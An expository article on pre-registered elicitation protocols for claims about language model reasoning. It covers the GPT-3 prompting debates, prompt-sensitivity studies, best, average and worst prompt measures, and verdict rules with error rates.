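# Pre-registered elicitation protocols for claims about language model reasoning

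## What a failed prompt shows and what it leaves open

A pre-registered elicitation protocol is a plan, written before testing starts, for finding out whether a language model can solve some kind of problem by reasoning. It lists the prompts, the computing effort and number of attempts allowed, and the rule for deciding the result. After an ordinary test, a model's defenders can blame a failure on the prompt, and skeptics can attribute a success to the prompt or the number of attempts. The protocol is meant to settle such disputes. Most of its parts already exist, but no agreed standard combines them. Psychologists and medical researchers register studies in advance, computer scientists have measured how much rewording a prompt changes a model's score, and independent groups have set mathematics tests for models.

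### Prompts, sampling and elicitation

A large language model is a program that takes in text and estimates what text is likely to follow. The text a user supplies is the prompt, which may be a question alone or a question preceded by instructions and worked examples. The model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, a sampling procedure picks one and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats. A setting called temperature affects which token is picked. At temperature 0 the procedure always picks the most probable token. At higher temperatures it sometimes picks less probable ones, so the same prompt can produce a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next.

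Elicitation is everything a tester does to get a model's best performance on a task, including the choice of wording, examples, tools, computing effort and number of tries. Typing in a bare question is also a choice of elicitation, and often a poor one. In the blog post *GPT-3* (2020), Arram Sabeti asked OpenAI's newly released model for story openings with the same title and invented author, changing only the line above them. Under "Here is an award winning short story", the model wrote polished literary sentences. When the line attributed the story to a fan-fiction site, the prose was plainer and had more spelling and grammar mistakes. Sabeti concluded that failure at a task proves only that the prompt did not work.

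### Competence and performance

That conclusion rests on a distinction Noam Chomsky drew for language in 1965, between what a speaker knows and what the speaker does on a given occasion. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, restate it for machines without referring to knowledge. Performance is how closely a system's behavior matches a standard of success on a task, and competence is the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. Either can occur without the other. A student can perform well without competence by cheating, or be well prepared but panic and fail.

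Developmental psychologists faced this problem long before anyone tested chatbots. In Jean Piaget's number test, a child sees two rows of tokens, matched one to one, and agrees that they are equal. The experimenter then rearranges one row and asks again, and many young children now say that the longer row has more. *Pragmatics in the False-Belief Task* recounts how McGarrigle and Donaldson kept the tokens and the question the same but had a "naughty teddy bear" disturb the row, apparently to spoil the game. More children then gave the right answer. A child who sees an adult deliberately move the tokens and then repeat the question may well think the question is about the change.

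The hypothesis that a child misunderstood the question can turn out false, though. In another well-known test, a child has to say where a character called Sally will look for an object that someone moved while she was away. Bloom and German (2000) point out that the child must take the question to mean where Sally will look, not where she should look. But Rubio Fernandez and Geurts (2016) cite a large meta-analysis in which the form of the question had no reliable effect on young children, and asking where Sally will look "first" helped only some age groups.

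Millière and Rathkopf describe a useful example. Lakretz and colleagues found that people outperformed language models at a hard grammatical task, making a verb agree with a distant subject across nested clauses. Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received none. With a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better, even on sentences nested more deeply than any the people had seen. The first result was a correct record of performance, but it supported no conclusion about which group had the greater competence, because the two groups were tested under different conditions.

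Sometimes prompting itself causes the failure. To test a model's grammar, a tester can ask it which is better English, "every child has studied" or "every child have studied", or can compare the probabilities the model assigns to the two sentences. Comparing probabilities often gives better results. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) proposes that a model's linguistic competence lies in those probabilities and its performance in its answers to prompts. No such direct measurement is available for multi-step reasoning, so testers have to rely on prompts.

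### The elicitation asymmetry

Write *P* for the set of all possible prompts and settings, and *S(p)* for the statement that the model solves problems of the stated kind under setup *p*. The claim that the model can do it, in its weakest form, is

∃*p* ∈ *P* : *S(p)*

and the denial is

∀*p* ∈ *P* : ¬*S(p)*.

A single working setup proves the claim. A tester who has tried *n* setups without success has shown only that those *n* fail, and the next one might still work. This is the elicitation asymmetry. *P* is finite, because a model accepts only so much text, but it is too large to test exhaustively. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 prompts of exactly 100 tokens.

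The denial becomes testable once the parties agree on a limited set of prompts. If the set *P*₀ contains twelve prompts, then twelve failures refute the claim that at least one of them works. The parties can also limit the effort, for instance by claiming that a practised user will find a working prompt within ten hours. A failed ten-hour search counts against that claim in a way that it could not count against a claim with no limit.

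Because a model's output can vary between tries, "fails under *p*" may mean "failed when someone tried it". If a setup succeeds with probability *q* on each independent try, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *q*)^*n*. After twenty straight failures, the usual 95% upper confidence bound on *q* is still about 14%. So the parties need a list of prompts with a number of tries and a pass mark for each.

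Leaving *P*, the set of allowed prompts, unbounded is also a problem for someone claiming that a model has an ability, because *P* then includes prompts that contain the answer. A model that can copy text will "solve" any problem when given such a prompt, so the claim is trivially true and provides no evidence about reasoning.

Failures can still be useful evidence. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) gives a usable rule: we should infer from a failure that a model lacks a capacity only if no equally good explanation of the failure is compatible with the model having it. The paper's example is the trouble models had counting the letters in "strawberry". A model may receive the word as three tokens, "str", "aw" and "berry", without direct access to the letters, so the mistake looks more like a problem of perception than of reasoning. This is a good explanation because we know how tokenization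 works independently of the failure. "Perhaps some other prompt would have worked" can be said after any failure, and on its own it carries very little weight.

### The GPT-3 exchange

People argued publicly about this asymmetry in the summer of 2020, when access to GPT-3 was limited. The GPT-3 results are now out of date, but the same arguments recur whenever a new model fails at a task.

Kevin Lacker's *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test* (July 2020) used OpenAI's default question-and-answer prompt, which contained five factual questions with correct answers. With this prompt, GPT-3 did well on trivia and common sense. But it also answered nonsense questions, saying that the sun has one eye, that it takes two rainbows to jump from Hawaii to seventeen, and that you sporgle a morgle by using a sporgle. Lacker observed that GPT-3 was not quite able to call a question nonsense. He noted that his prompt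 contained no example of a nonsense question, and warned that other prompts could change the result drastically.

Nick Cammarata, who worked at OpenAI, replied with a new opening for the prompt. It described a conversation with a brilliant AI that answers normal questions and says "yo be real" to nonsense ones, and it included two examples. GPT-3 then gave that reply to nonsense questions it had answered before. Sabeti's *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense* reported a larger trial with more examples in the prompt and temperature 0. The model correctly classified 14 of 15 nonsense questions and 29 of 36 sensible ones. Most of its errors were on sensible questions that nobody could answer, such as what Cleopatra had for breakfast on the day she met Caesar. In a case outside that tally, it also replied "yo be real" when asked why Hawaii has so many rainbows, apparently because a nonsense example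 in the prompt mentioned both Hawaii and rainbows.

GPT-3 at first rejected "How does a computer hard drive work?" Sabeti saw that both of the "how" questions among the prompt's examples were nonsense, so he added two sensible ones. GPT-3 then gave a proper answer, and he counted the question as a success in the final 29. He reported all this openly, but he had scored the prompt on a question he had used to adjust it.

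The pseudonymous writer Gwern stated the general lesson in a tweet on 17 July 2020: "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." He added that he eventually found a prompt and settings that worked in the overwhelming majority of cases where GPT-3 had failed him. The first claim is a matter of logic, but the second is empirical, and he doesn't say in the tweet how many searches he made or how long each one took.

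Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, two long-standing critics of language models, took the other side in August in *GPT-3, Bloviator* (Marcus and Davis, 2020). OpenAI had not given them access to GPT-3, so a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran their tests. In one test story, someone pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued: "You are now dead." Marcus and Davis granted that a rewritten prompt produced the right answer, but objected that nobody can know in advance which wording will do so. This is a strong objection, because if a person has to know the right answer to recognize the right prompt, the person is supplying part of the solution. They were denying that the model is reliable, which is compatible with Gwern's slogan, since he was defending the existence of a working prompt.

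*Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* lists every test run for the study on GPT-3 itself, a total of 157 runs covering about 80 distinct examples, nearly all tried at two settings. It marks 71 runs as successes, 70 as failures and 16 as flawed. The paper calls these totals "essentially meaningless" because the examples were first tried on AI Dungeon, a text game built on a version of GPT-3, and those that got reasonable answers were discarded without a record. The marking is also debatable. In one continuation, a diner without a spoon asks a neighbor to share his, and the paper marks this as a failure on the ground that nobody does that in a restaurant.

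A published list of failed prompts at least allows others to rerun them. In 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander tried six of them on a newer version of GPT-3 and found four clearly right answers. Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, then ran 80 examples and counted 40 successes, 32 failures and 8 flawed answers, a success rate of 50%, up from 45%. They pointed out that Alexander had retested only old failures, so his method could detect improvement but not decline. The newer model did do worse on some examples. When asked how many frogs are on a log if six sit on it, two leave and three join, the 2020 model correctly answered seven, but the 2022 model answered five. Marcus, in *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, argued that the general weaknesses mattered, not whether particular test strings replicated. That may be so, but testing for a general weakness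 still requires someone to choose particular strings.

Davis's test of "yo be real" came in the same month, two years after the original. He was responding to a LessWrong post, *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 nonsense*, in which the user rictic answered the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter's use of nonsense questions against GPT-3 with a prompt much like Cammarata's. Davis (2022) suspected that the model was separating ordinary questions from unusual ones, and predicted that it would answer "yo be real" to questions that were odd but meaningful. He changed the prompt to allow a third reply, "I don't know", and added three examples. GPT-3 answered "yo be real" when asked whether there are as many muses as planets in the solar system, and whether any Dutch landscape painting hangs within a mile of a hot dog stand. It answered "I don't know" when asked whether someone can put a tomato on top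 of a driver's license. From a very small sample, Davis judged that GPT-3 told the three categories apart better than chance but not reliably.

Davis anticipated the objection that he had tested his own prompt rather than rictic's, so he also ran some of the questions with rictic's exact wording. The sensible questions that had drawn "yo be real" drew it again. Readers of the LessWrong post got conflicting results. One reported that GPT-3 rejected a question about Warren Harding's great-grandparents; another tried the same question repeatedly and got several different pairs of names and one "yo be real". A later comment reported that the newly released ChatGPT handled one reader's list of questions without any special prompt. After that, the dispute no longer mattered in practice, but the question about GPT-3 remained unsettled.

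### When the success is suspect

The opposite problem is assisted success, where a right answer is partly due to the tester. Hints in the prompt can provide this help. The rewritten grape juice question given to GPT-3 included a statement that some of the mixtures were dangerous and others fine, along with two answer options, "dangerous" and "safe". A random guess would be right half the time, and five independent guesses would include at least one right answer 97% of the time, so a skeptic who hears that some rewording worked can reasonably ask how many were tried.

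The nonsense prompt contains a subtler hint, as a commenter on *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 nonsense* pointed out. Nonsense questions are rare in ordinary text, so a model starts with a low probability that any given question is nonsense, perhaps 1 in 10,000. Announcing that some questions will be nonsense might raise this to 1 in 3. Both figures are the commenter's guesses. To reach 80% from 1 in 10,000, the evidence in the question itself has to favor nonsense by a factor of about 40,000, while from 1 in 3 a factor of 8 is enough. A crude cue, such as two words that seldom occur together, might supply the smaller factor. The successes under Cammarata's prompt were therefore real, but the task was easier than Lacker's.

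Repeated tries make a right answer more likely, even without a hint. A model that is right 5% of the time has a 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%, chance of being right at least once in 20 independent tries. If the tester then shows only the right answer, readers will mistake a rare result for a typical one. The forum post *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?* listed ways this was happening in 2020. The software let users undo and retry, or trim a weak ending. People shared only the interesting transcripts, and readers then passed on the most striking of those. Even careful users selected outputs. Sabeti said his story openings were the first five results for each prompt, without cherry-picking, and disclosed that he had left out 4 of 24 outputs because they were not stories.

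Gwern replied in that thread that bad prompting is far more misleading than selection. He argued that selection can make a one-in-a-hundred answer look typical, but a bad prompt at temperature 0 can make a model give the same wrong answer every time, even when better settings would nearly always produce the right one. Critics, he said, also share bad samples even more eagerly than enthusiasts share good ones. He may have been right about how much larger the effect of bad prompting is, but nobody could check because neither side had kept a full record of what it tried.

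A high score obtained without cherry-picking also doesn't establish what produced it. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which GPT-3.5 scored higher on two logic benchmarks when the prompt told it to avoid logical reasoning. It is hard to attribute that improvement to better logic. No choice of prompt can answer the philosophical question of how far behavioral results can establish competence.

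### Preregistration

Preregistration means making a dated, fixed record of a study's hypotheses, methods and planned analysis before collecting the data. Medical researchers enter clinical trials in public registries, and many psychologists began preregistering studies in the 2010s, after well-known findings in their field failed to replicate. The record lets readers separate what the researchers predicted from what they noticed afterwards. Researchers can still change course or explore the data if they report the change and label the exploration. Registries offer templates, though researchers do not always follow them.

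Pre-registration is attractive for language models because one document can deal with both complaints. A dated list of prompts replaces the unbounded set *P* with a bounded set *P*₀, so a run of failures refutes a definite claim, and the claimant cannot respond by proposing another prompt. The document also specifies how many answers the model may give and which one counts, so a skeptic can see whether a success was the only attempt or the best of fifty. It would also have required Sabeti to repair his prompt on one set of questions and score it on another, and Marcus and Davis to record the examples they discarded.

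Registering a poor set of prompts in advance does not make them better. A skeptic can register one careless prompt that the model is likely to fail, and a proponent can register a prompt full of hints. Anyone who reads the plan can see either choice, but registration does not establish which prompts would have been fair.

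## Stating the reasoning claim so that a test can refute it

Even with an agreed set of prompts, the claim "Models cannot reason deductively" leaves open which models it covers, what counts as deduction and how often a model has to fail for the claim to hold. *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities* (2024) applies a rule from political science to such cases, which is to define the vague concept precisely before turning it into test questions. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, warns that weak links between the tasks and the ability they are supposed to measure can lead to poorly supported claims.

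A claim that a model can do deduction needs to specify which skill it means. *LogicSkills* (Rabern, Mondorf and Plank, 2026) separates three: translating premises into formal logic, judging whether a conclusion follows, and constructing a counterexample when it doesn't. Conventional instruction-tuned models did well at judging conclusions and much worse at the other two skills, while newer models trained to reason at length did well at all three. Two people testing "deduction" on the same conventional model could therefore have correctly reported opposite results because they tested different skills.

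### The six items of a bounded claim

A claim becomes testable once the parties fill in six items. The list is a proposal, not an established standard. In this example, the skeptic expects the model to do no better than guessing.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Model version | One dated release of one model, with its reasoning mode on |
| Family of problems | 32 if-then rules about made-up words, and a yes/no question about whether a stated goal follows; "yes" is right half the time |
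| Information shown | The rules in random order, the starting facts and the question; no worked examples, tools or web access |
| Prompt rule | One prompt per problem, drawn at random from a fixed list of twelve |
| Budget | One answer per problem and at most 32,000 tokens, hidden reasoning included; an unfinished answer counts as wrong |
| Pass mark | Out of 60 problems, 42 or more correct supports the claimant and 36 or fewer supports the skeptic |

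This claim is much narrower than the slogan. If the model fails, the claimant was wrong about only one release and one family of problems. If it passes, the result counts against the universal statement that no model can reason deductively, provided the skeptic agreed beforehand that these problems require deduction.

The model version matters because people easily infer a general trait from one result. The checklist in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) distinguishes an existence proof, which shows that some system behaved in a certain way at one time, from a generalizable claim. A statement that a model has some capacity counts as a generalizable claim, even if the writer never mentions future behavior.

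The definition of the problem family has to specify a difficulty level. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* includes a test much like the one in the table, with each problem in two equivalent wordings. GPT-4.1 got both wordings right for 90% of problems with four rules, but for only 36% of problems with 32 rules. Guessing would give about 25%. A claimant and a skeptic could each find support in those results by choosing a different number of rules.

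The information shown to a model can accidentally include the answer. In the same study's main test, the model reads a shuffled set of statements about who stands in front of whom, then answers a question about two of the people. An early version also listed everyone's names in the order they stood. Qwen3.5-27B scored 90.5% with that list and 77.3% after the researchers shuffled the names.

A test with a token budget needs a rule for scoring unfinished answers. When Qwen3.5-27B could think for up to 24,000 tokens, it correctly answered 99.6% of the reworded problems it finished, but only 79.1% of all the reworded problems. A prediction of at least 80% accuracy would therefore have held if the test scored only finished answers, but failed if it counted unfinished ones as wrong.

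### Best, average and worst prompts

"The model can do it" may mean that some prompt within the budget works, that an ordinary prompt works, or that every reasonable rewording works. To see how the measures differ, let *c(p, i)* be 1 if the model solves problem *i* under prompt *p*, and 0 if it doesn't. With *m* problems, the accuracy of a prompt is

*a(p)* = (1/*m*) Σᵢ *c(p, i)*.

The best result, max *a(p)*, tests the claim that some prompt works, where *a(p)* is the result for prompt *p*. The average of *a(p)* over the list of prompts tests the claim about an ordinary prompt, and the worst result, min *a(p)*, tests the claim about every rewording.

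Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, proposed the best and average measures after testing 20 models on 39 tasks with many paraphrased instructions. They recommended the best result for a developer who will build one fixed prompt into a product, and the average for judging how well a model handles different wordings. On a task about rhyming words, two small models, Falcon-Instruct-7b and Vicuna-13b, tied for first place at 74% with their best prompts but averaged only 17% and 15%. With a pass mark of 50%, both would pass on the best measure, which tests whether a model can do the task under some prompt, but fail badly on the average, which reflects how it does under an ordinary one.

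Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, argued for using a model's worst result across wordings as a lower bound on its performance. They wrote ten paraphrases of each request and had a GPT-4 model compare the answers with its own answers. Llama-2-70B-chat had a win rate of 54.9% with the best wording of each request, 29.2% on average and 9.4% with the worst. The worst wording was also hard to predict. Even within the Llama family, the models had the same worst wording for only 2% of requests, so a tester has to run every wording.

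These figures for Llama use the best or worst wording for each request, not the single prompt that works best or worst overall. The difference is large when guessing is possible. A model that guesses on yes/no questions will get at least one right answer from twelve wordings 99.98% of the time, although no single prompt does better than about 50%. Taking the worst wording for each problem has the opposite effect. A model that is right 95% of the time, independently for each wording, gets all twelve right on only 54% of problems. The parties should therefore state whether one prompt must work for all the problems or each problem may have its own.

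Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, used the per-question version on 13 models and four benchmarks of factual and mathematical questions. They measured how many questions a model got right under at least one paraphrase, how many it got right under all paraphrases, and its average score across paraphrases. The average stayed within 7.3 points of the score on the original wording, but results on individual questions were less stable. GPT-4.1 was right under some paraphrases and wrong under others for 7.7% of problems on one mathematics benchmark, as was the small Qwen-3 0.6B for 47.6% on another. Faghih and colleagues take success under at least one paraphrase as a sign of latent knowledge. That is more plausible for their open-ended questions than it would be for yes/no questions, where repeated guessing produces the same pattern.

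"Reasonable rewording" also needs a definition. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) kept the logic of its questions fixed and varied how they were asked. On questions beginning "does it not follow", 21 of 29 models scored at least 10 points lower than on other negated forms, and Opus 4.7 scored at least 60 points lower. A skeptic can call this a failure to handle a simple negation, while a claimant can reply that "does it not follow that...?" usually invites a yes in everyday English. Both positions are defensible, so the parties have to decide before they see any scores whether to include the phrase.

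### A verdict rule with three outcomes

Suppose the skeptic predicts at most 50% correct and the claimant predicts at least 80%. They draw 60 problems independently from the agreed family, allow one answer to each, and award the verdict to the claimant if the model gets 39 or more right. This cut-off is 65%, halfway between the predictions. If *X* is the number correct, the chance of wrongly siding with the claimant when the true rate is 50% is

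P(*X* ≥ 39) = Σ C(60, *k*) 0.5^60, summed from *k* = 39 to 60, or about 1.4%.

The chance of wrongly siding with the skeptic when the true rate is 80% is

P(*X* ≤ 38) = Σ C(60, *k*) 0.8^*k* 0.2^(60−*k*), summed from *k* = 0 to 38, or about 0.2%.

The usual normal approximation gives 0.1% for the second figure, about half its exact value. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against such approximations for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions, and the exact sum is easy to compute.

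Both error rates are low, but the rule works badly if neither party is right. A model with a true rate of 65% would get at least 39 problems right about 56% of the time, so the verdict would be nearly random. Adding an "undecided" outcome reduces this problem. Clinical researchers often use a similar traffic-light rule in pilot trials to decide whether to go ahead with a full trial, stop, or pause. For the 60-problem test, the parties could treat 37 to 41 correct as undecided. The result for a model at 65% would then be undecided about half the time, and each side would win about a quarter of the time. A wider band would catch more of these cases but would also leave more tests undecided when one party is right.

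| Test | Wrong verdict, true rate 50% | Wrong verdict, true rate 80% | Undecided, true rate 50% | Undecided, true rate 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 problems, pass at 39 | 1.4% | 0.2% | none | none |
| 60 problems, undecided from 37 to 41 | 0.1% | 0.03% | 4.5% | 2.2% |
| 15 problems, pass at 10 | 15% | 6% | none | none |
| 15 problems, undecided from 9 to 11 | 1.8% | 1.8% | 29% | 33% |

With 15 problems and a single cut-off, a guessing model would pass about one time in seven. Adding an undecided band reduces the error rates to below 2%, but about three tests in ten are then inconclusive, even when one of the parties is exactly right.

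The parties must also decide what happens after an undecided result. In *Three-outcome designs for external pilot trials with progression criteria*, Wilson, Hudson and Brown (2024) point out that an undecided result can still lead to a wrong decision. The total error is the chance of an immediate wrong verdict plus the chance of an undecided result multiplied by the chance of then deciding wrongly. If the claimant and skeptic settled undecided results by an argument that reached the wrong verdict half the time, the error at a true rate of 50% would be 0.1% + 0.5 × 4.5%, or about 2.4%, compared with 1.4% from the single cut-off. They can avoid this by leaving the result undecided or by planning in advance to test more problems. Wilson and colleagues found that allowing for an intermediate outcome generally requires a larger sample.

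These calculations also depend on which of the three claims is being tested. They apply to the claim about an ordinary prompt, because drawing a prompt at random for each problem makes the chance of a right answer equal to the average across the listed prompts. If the claimant can instead run all twelve prompts on the same 60 problems and keep the best score, a model that guesses has about a 15% chance of reaching 39 with at least one prompt, assuming the scores are independent. Mizrahi and colleagues recommend checking the winning prompt on new problems, which would bring that chance back to 1.4%.

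The 60 problems must also be independent. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect of dependence using school mathematics problems made by changing the details in a template. The score's standard deviation was 2.7 percentage points on 100 problems from 100 templates and 9.2 points on 100 problems from ten templates. Under the standard formula, using *v* variants of each template multiplies the variance by 1 + (*v* − 1)ρ, where ρ is the correlation between variants of the same template. Qiu estimated ρ at 0.74. At that value, 60 problems from ten templates would carry about as much information as 13 independent ones, so the test would be no better than the 15-problem version. The loss would be smaller with one answer per problem, because Qiu's estimate comes from success rates over 16 attempts and single answers are noisier. It would also be smaller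 for material with a lower correlation, such as coding tasks from the same software repository, where ρ was only about 0.04.

### A competence profile instead of a single score

A model can pass at one difficulty level and fail at a slightly higher one. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* proposes replacing the single score with a competence profile. The tester fixes a logical rule, generates problems of increasing size that all follow it, and presents each problem in at least two wordings with the same answer. The model counts as competent only if it answers correctly under every wording at every size. This is a strict version of the claim that the model succeeds under every reasonable rewording.

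The main test uses the line of people described above. A problem with *n* people has *n* − 1 statements such as "Amy is in front of Bob", in random order, and a yes/no question about the two people at the ends of the line. The reworded version turns some statements around ("Bob is behind Amy") and shuffles the whole list again. The researchers ran 200 pairs of original and reworded problems at each of nine sizes, from 4 people to 1,024, on six models with reasoning turned off or set to its minimum.

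| Model | Original wording right | Reworded version right | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.1% | 87.1% | 83.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 93.1% | 89.8% | 85.4% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 81.4% | 72.9% | 63.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 75.9% | 71.4% | 59.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | 70.0% | 72.0% | 54.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 55.6% | 53.3% | 33.2% |

The last column, which covers only pairs with two readable answers, can't be calculated from the first two. GPT-5-mini scored 70% and 72%, so the share of pairs with both answers right could be anywhere from 42% to 70%. The profile also shows where a model starts to fail. GPT-4.1 got both versions right for 97.0% of pairs with 4 people, but for only 56.8% of pairs with 1,024.

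Changing "front" and "behind" to "left" and "right" changed the models' ranking. GPT-4.1's score fell from 93.1% to 70.9%, while Qwen3.5-27B's rose from 81.4% to 86.2%. GPT-4.1 answered "yes" to 78% of the left/right questions, although "yes" was correct for half of them.

Allowing the model to reason removed most of the failures. GPT-5.4 at high effort scored 99.9% on the original wording and 99.4% on the reworded version across all nine sizes. With 2,048 people, it scored 94.0% and 65.0% respectively, but the researchers also changed how they reworded the statements at that size, so the drop may not be due to length alone.

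GPT-4.1 sometimes gives different answers to the same prompt, so rewording doesn't explain all of the disagreement between wordings. Its two answers agreed 96.4% of the time when the prompt was repeated exactly, compared with 87.9% for the original and reworded versions. The ordering task also has a shortcut. Each person at the end of the line appears in only one statement, so a model can answer by finding that statement, without linking the others. A high score is therefore weak evidence of multi-step deduction, and a low score may reflect trouble finding one sentence among a thousand. The test with if-then rules was designed to have no such shortcut, but its larger sets of rules also tended to involve longer proofs and more irrelevant material, so its results don't isolate the effect of proof length either.

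A profile can't settle a dispute without a rule for deciding whether the claim holds. A rule based on the size at which a model first drops below some threshold can be very unstable. The researchers simulated repeating their test with 200 new pairs per size and a threshold of 85% agreement between wordings. GPT-5 first fell below the threshold at the same size as before in only half the simulations, because its agreement rate was close to 85% around that size. A claimant and a skeptic would do better to choose a few sizes in advance and set a pass mark for each. If they score pairs instead of single questions, they also need different pass marks, because a model that guesses gets a single yes/no question right half the time but both versions right only a quarter of the time.

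## Fixing the prompts before the test

The 60-problem test described above draws each prompt from a list of twelve, and whoever writes that list can influence the result. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) shows this for embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that software can compare them. By giving one model its best prompts and its rivals their worst, the researchers could put any model in the study in first place, including one that otherwise came last. They call this an upper bound, since developers who submit a model to a public leaderboard control only their own prompt. But this kind of manipulation is a realistic worry when one side of a dispute designs the whole test.

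### Building a standard prompt set

A standard prompt set is a list of prompts, or a rule for generating them, that the parties fix before the test and publish in full. There is no agreed way to build one, so the proposal below combines parts that researchers have used separately.

The list should vary the wording and the answer format independently. Six ways of stating the task, each combined with two ways of answering (freely, or with a last line reading "Answer: yes" or "Answer: no"), make 12 prompts. That may well be enough, because when Hua, Tang and colleagues measured how much scores and rankings varied between prompts on a set of school science questions, they got nearly the same results with 12 prompts as with more than 100 (*Flaw or Artifact?*, 2025).

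*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) prints its five templates for reasoning questions word for word, so anyone can reuse them. One gives a plain instruction, another moves the instruction in front of the question, a third adds three worked examples, a fourth asks the model to think step by step, and the last gives only the question followed by "The answer is:". The plain template tells the model to answer with only a letter, while the step-by-step template allows 256 tokens of text. A difference between those two scores could therefore come from the wording or from how much the model can write before answering. In a test of reasoning, every prompt should allow the same amount of text for reasoning.

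Each rewording must also keep the original question's meaning. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), a study of how models make decisions, used a procedure that would also suit reasoning problems. A language model rewrote each of 285 prompts without answering it. Two judges then checked every rewrite for equivalent meaning, unchanged constraints, natural English and a real change of wording. The researchers dropped any rewrite that either judge failed on any of these checks. They kept 262 rewrites, selected without using the tested models' answers.

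People should check the rewordings too. In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) had one language model reword benchmark problems and another discard any rewording that changed the answer. In their opening example, the model Phi-4 correctly adds up the thicknesses of four books in several versions, but when the problem becomes a series of questions, it replies that it has too little information. The abridged rewording printed in the paper gives none of the thicknesses, and if the full version also omits them, Phi-4 was right. Two of the paper's rewording types, removing content and adding ambiguity, could easily change a problem. Thakur and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare their automatic checks with human judgment.

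The parties also need a rule against hints. They could require every prompt to be a template with a single blank for the problem, written by someone who has not seen the test problems. Such a template can't reveal the answer to one particular problem, but it can still help with the whole family. For example, "Check for a tempting shortcut" is a hint when the problems are built around tempting shortcuts, even though it reads like general advice. Worked examples can also be hints, because an example built from the same problem template as a test problem shows most of the solution.

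Worked examples also have less predictable effects. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes tests of base models, which are trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. Longer worked solutions in the prompt generally raised their scores on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. For harder problems, the developers left examples out because examples can limit how long a model reasons. On a task about suffix trees, a data structure for searching text, *Can LLMs Reason Structurally?* (2025) reports a score of 0 with no special prompting, 0.28 with three worked examples and 0.87 with a short request for step-by-step reasoning. Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026) found in *SyntaxBench* that extra examples could help a model with its reasoning mode on and hurt it with the mode off, or the reverse.

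Leaving out worked examples is a sensible default for a model trained to reason at length. If one party thinks the task is unclear without them, the parties can run the whole set with and without them and report both results. They also shouldn't assume that asking for step-by-step reasoning is harmless. In *GSM-Plus-BN* (2026), a test of mathematics in Bangla, doing so helped most models but cut the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B from 90.15% to 66.88%.

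### How far wording moves scores

Researchers disagree about how much the choice of prompts matters. Thakur and colleagues gave eight open models about 20 rewordings of each of 1,500 problems from three benchmarks. On average, the share of problems a model solved under at least one wording was 74.7 percentage points higher than the share it solved under every wording. On grade-school mathematics, Phi-4 solved 93.4% of the problems in their original wording, 38.2% under every wording and 99.2% under at least one.

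These figures greatly exaggerate the effect of swapping one prompt for another, since occasional mistakes add up over 21 wordings. A model with 95% accuracy on each wording and independent errors would get all 21 right on only 34% of problems. Phi-4's 38.2% is therefore compatible with little or no drop under a typical rewording. Thakur and colleagues also found that strong models lose more from rewording than they gain, while weak models often gain more. Much of this difference comes from the models' starting scores, since a model that scores 93% can gain at most 7 points but can lose 93.

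Some of the spread comes from the scoring. When Thakur and colleagues replaced the models that checked the rewordings and graded the answers, the average share of problems that a model solved in the original wording but failed in at least one rewording fell from 45.9% to 36.2%.

Hua and colleagues argue that faulty scoring explains much of the prompt sensitivity in earlier studies. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompts each. The older way to score a multiple-choice question takes the option the model assigns the highest probability as its answer. With this method, Gemma-2's accuracy on the science questions had a standard deviation of 0.28 across prompts. When another language model read Gemma-2's written answers and compared them with the correct ones, the standard deviation was 0.005. For the four open models, the average correlation between the rankings produced by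 different prompts rose from 0.30 to 0.92. On competition mathematics, using a program that recognized equivalent formulas instead of a language model gave results about as stable.

As in the study by Faghih and colleagues, though, results on individual problems changed even though the totals were stable. Hua and colleagues had people grade one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 prompts. The 12 answers were all right or all wrong for 68% of the competition mathematics questions but only 52% of the graduate-level science questions. These changes matter mainly for the claim that a model succeeds under every reasonable rewording.

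Reasoning models create a further scoring problem, because the final answer may be anywhere in a long text. *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (Jo, Lee and colleagues, 2025) applied five extraction rules to five open reasoning models. Qwen3-8B beat the larger Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B under a rule that accepted only set phrases such as "Answer: X", but Qwen3-14B came first under a rule that took the last single capital letter. Jo and colleagues suggest giving the model its own reasoning back, followed by "Answer:", and scoring what it writes next. This raised scores by 1.2 to 5.0 points over the best extraction rule for each model and ranked the three Qwen models in order of size. However, the restated answer sometimes differs from the one in the reasoning, so this method can change the result.

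The parties therefore have to fix the extraction rule along with the prompts. If a language model does the grading, they should also fix its instructions, because graders can be sensitive to wording too. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) examines this problem.

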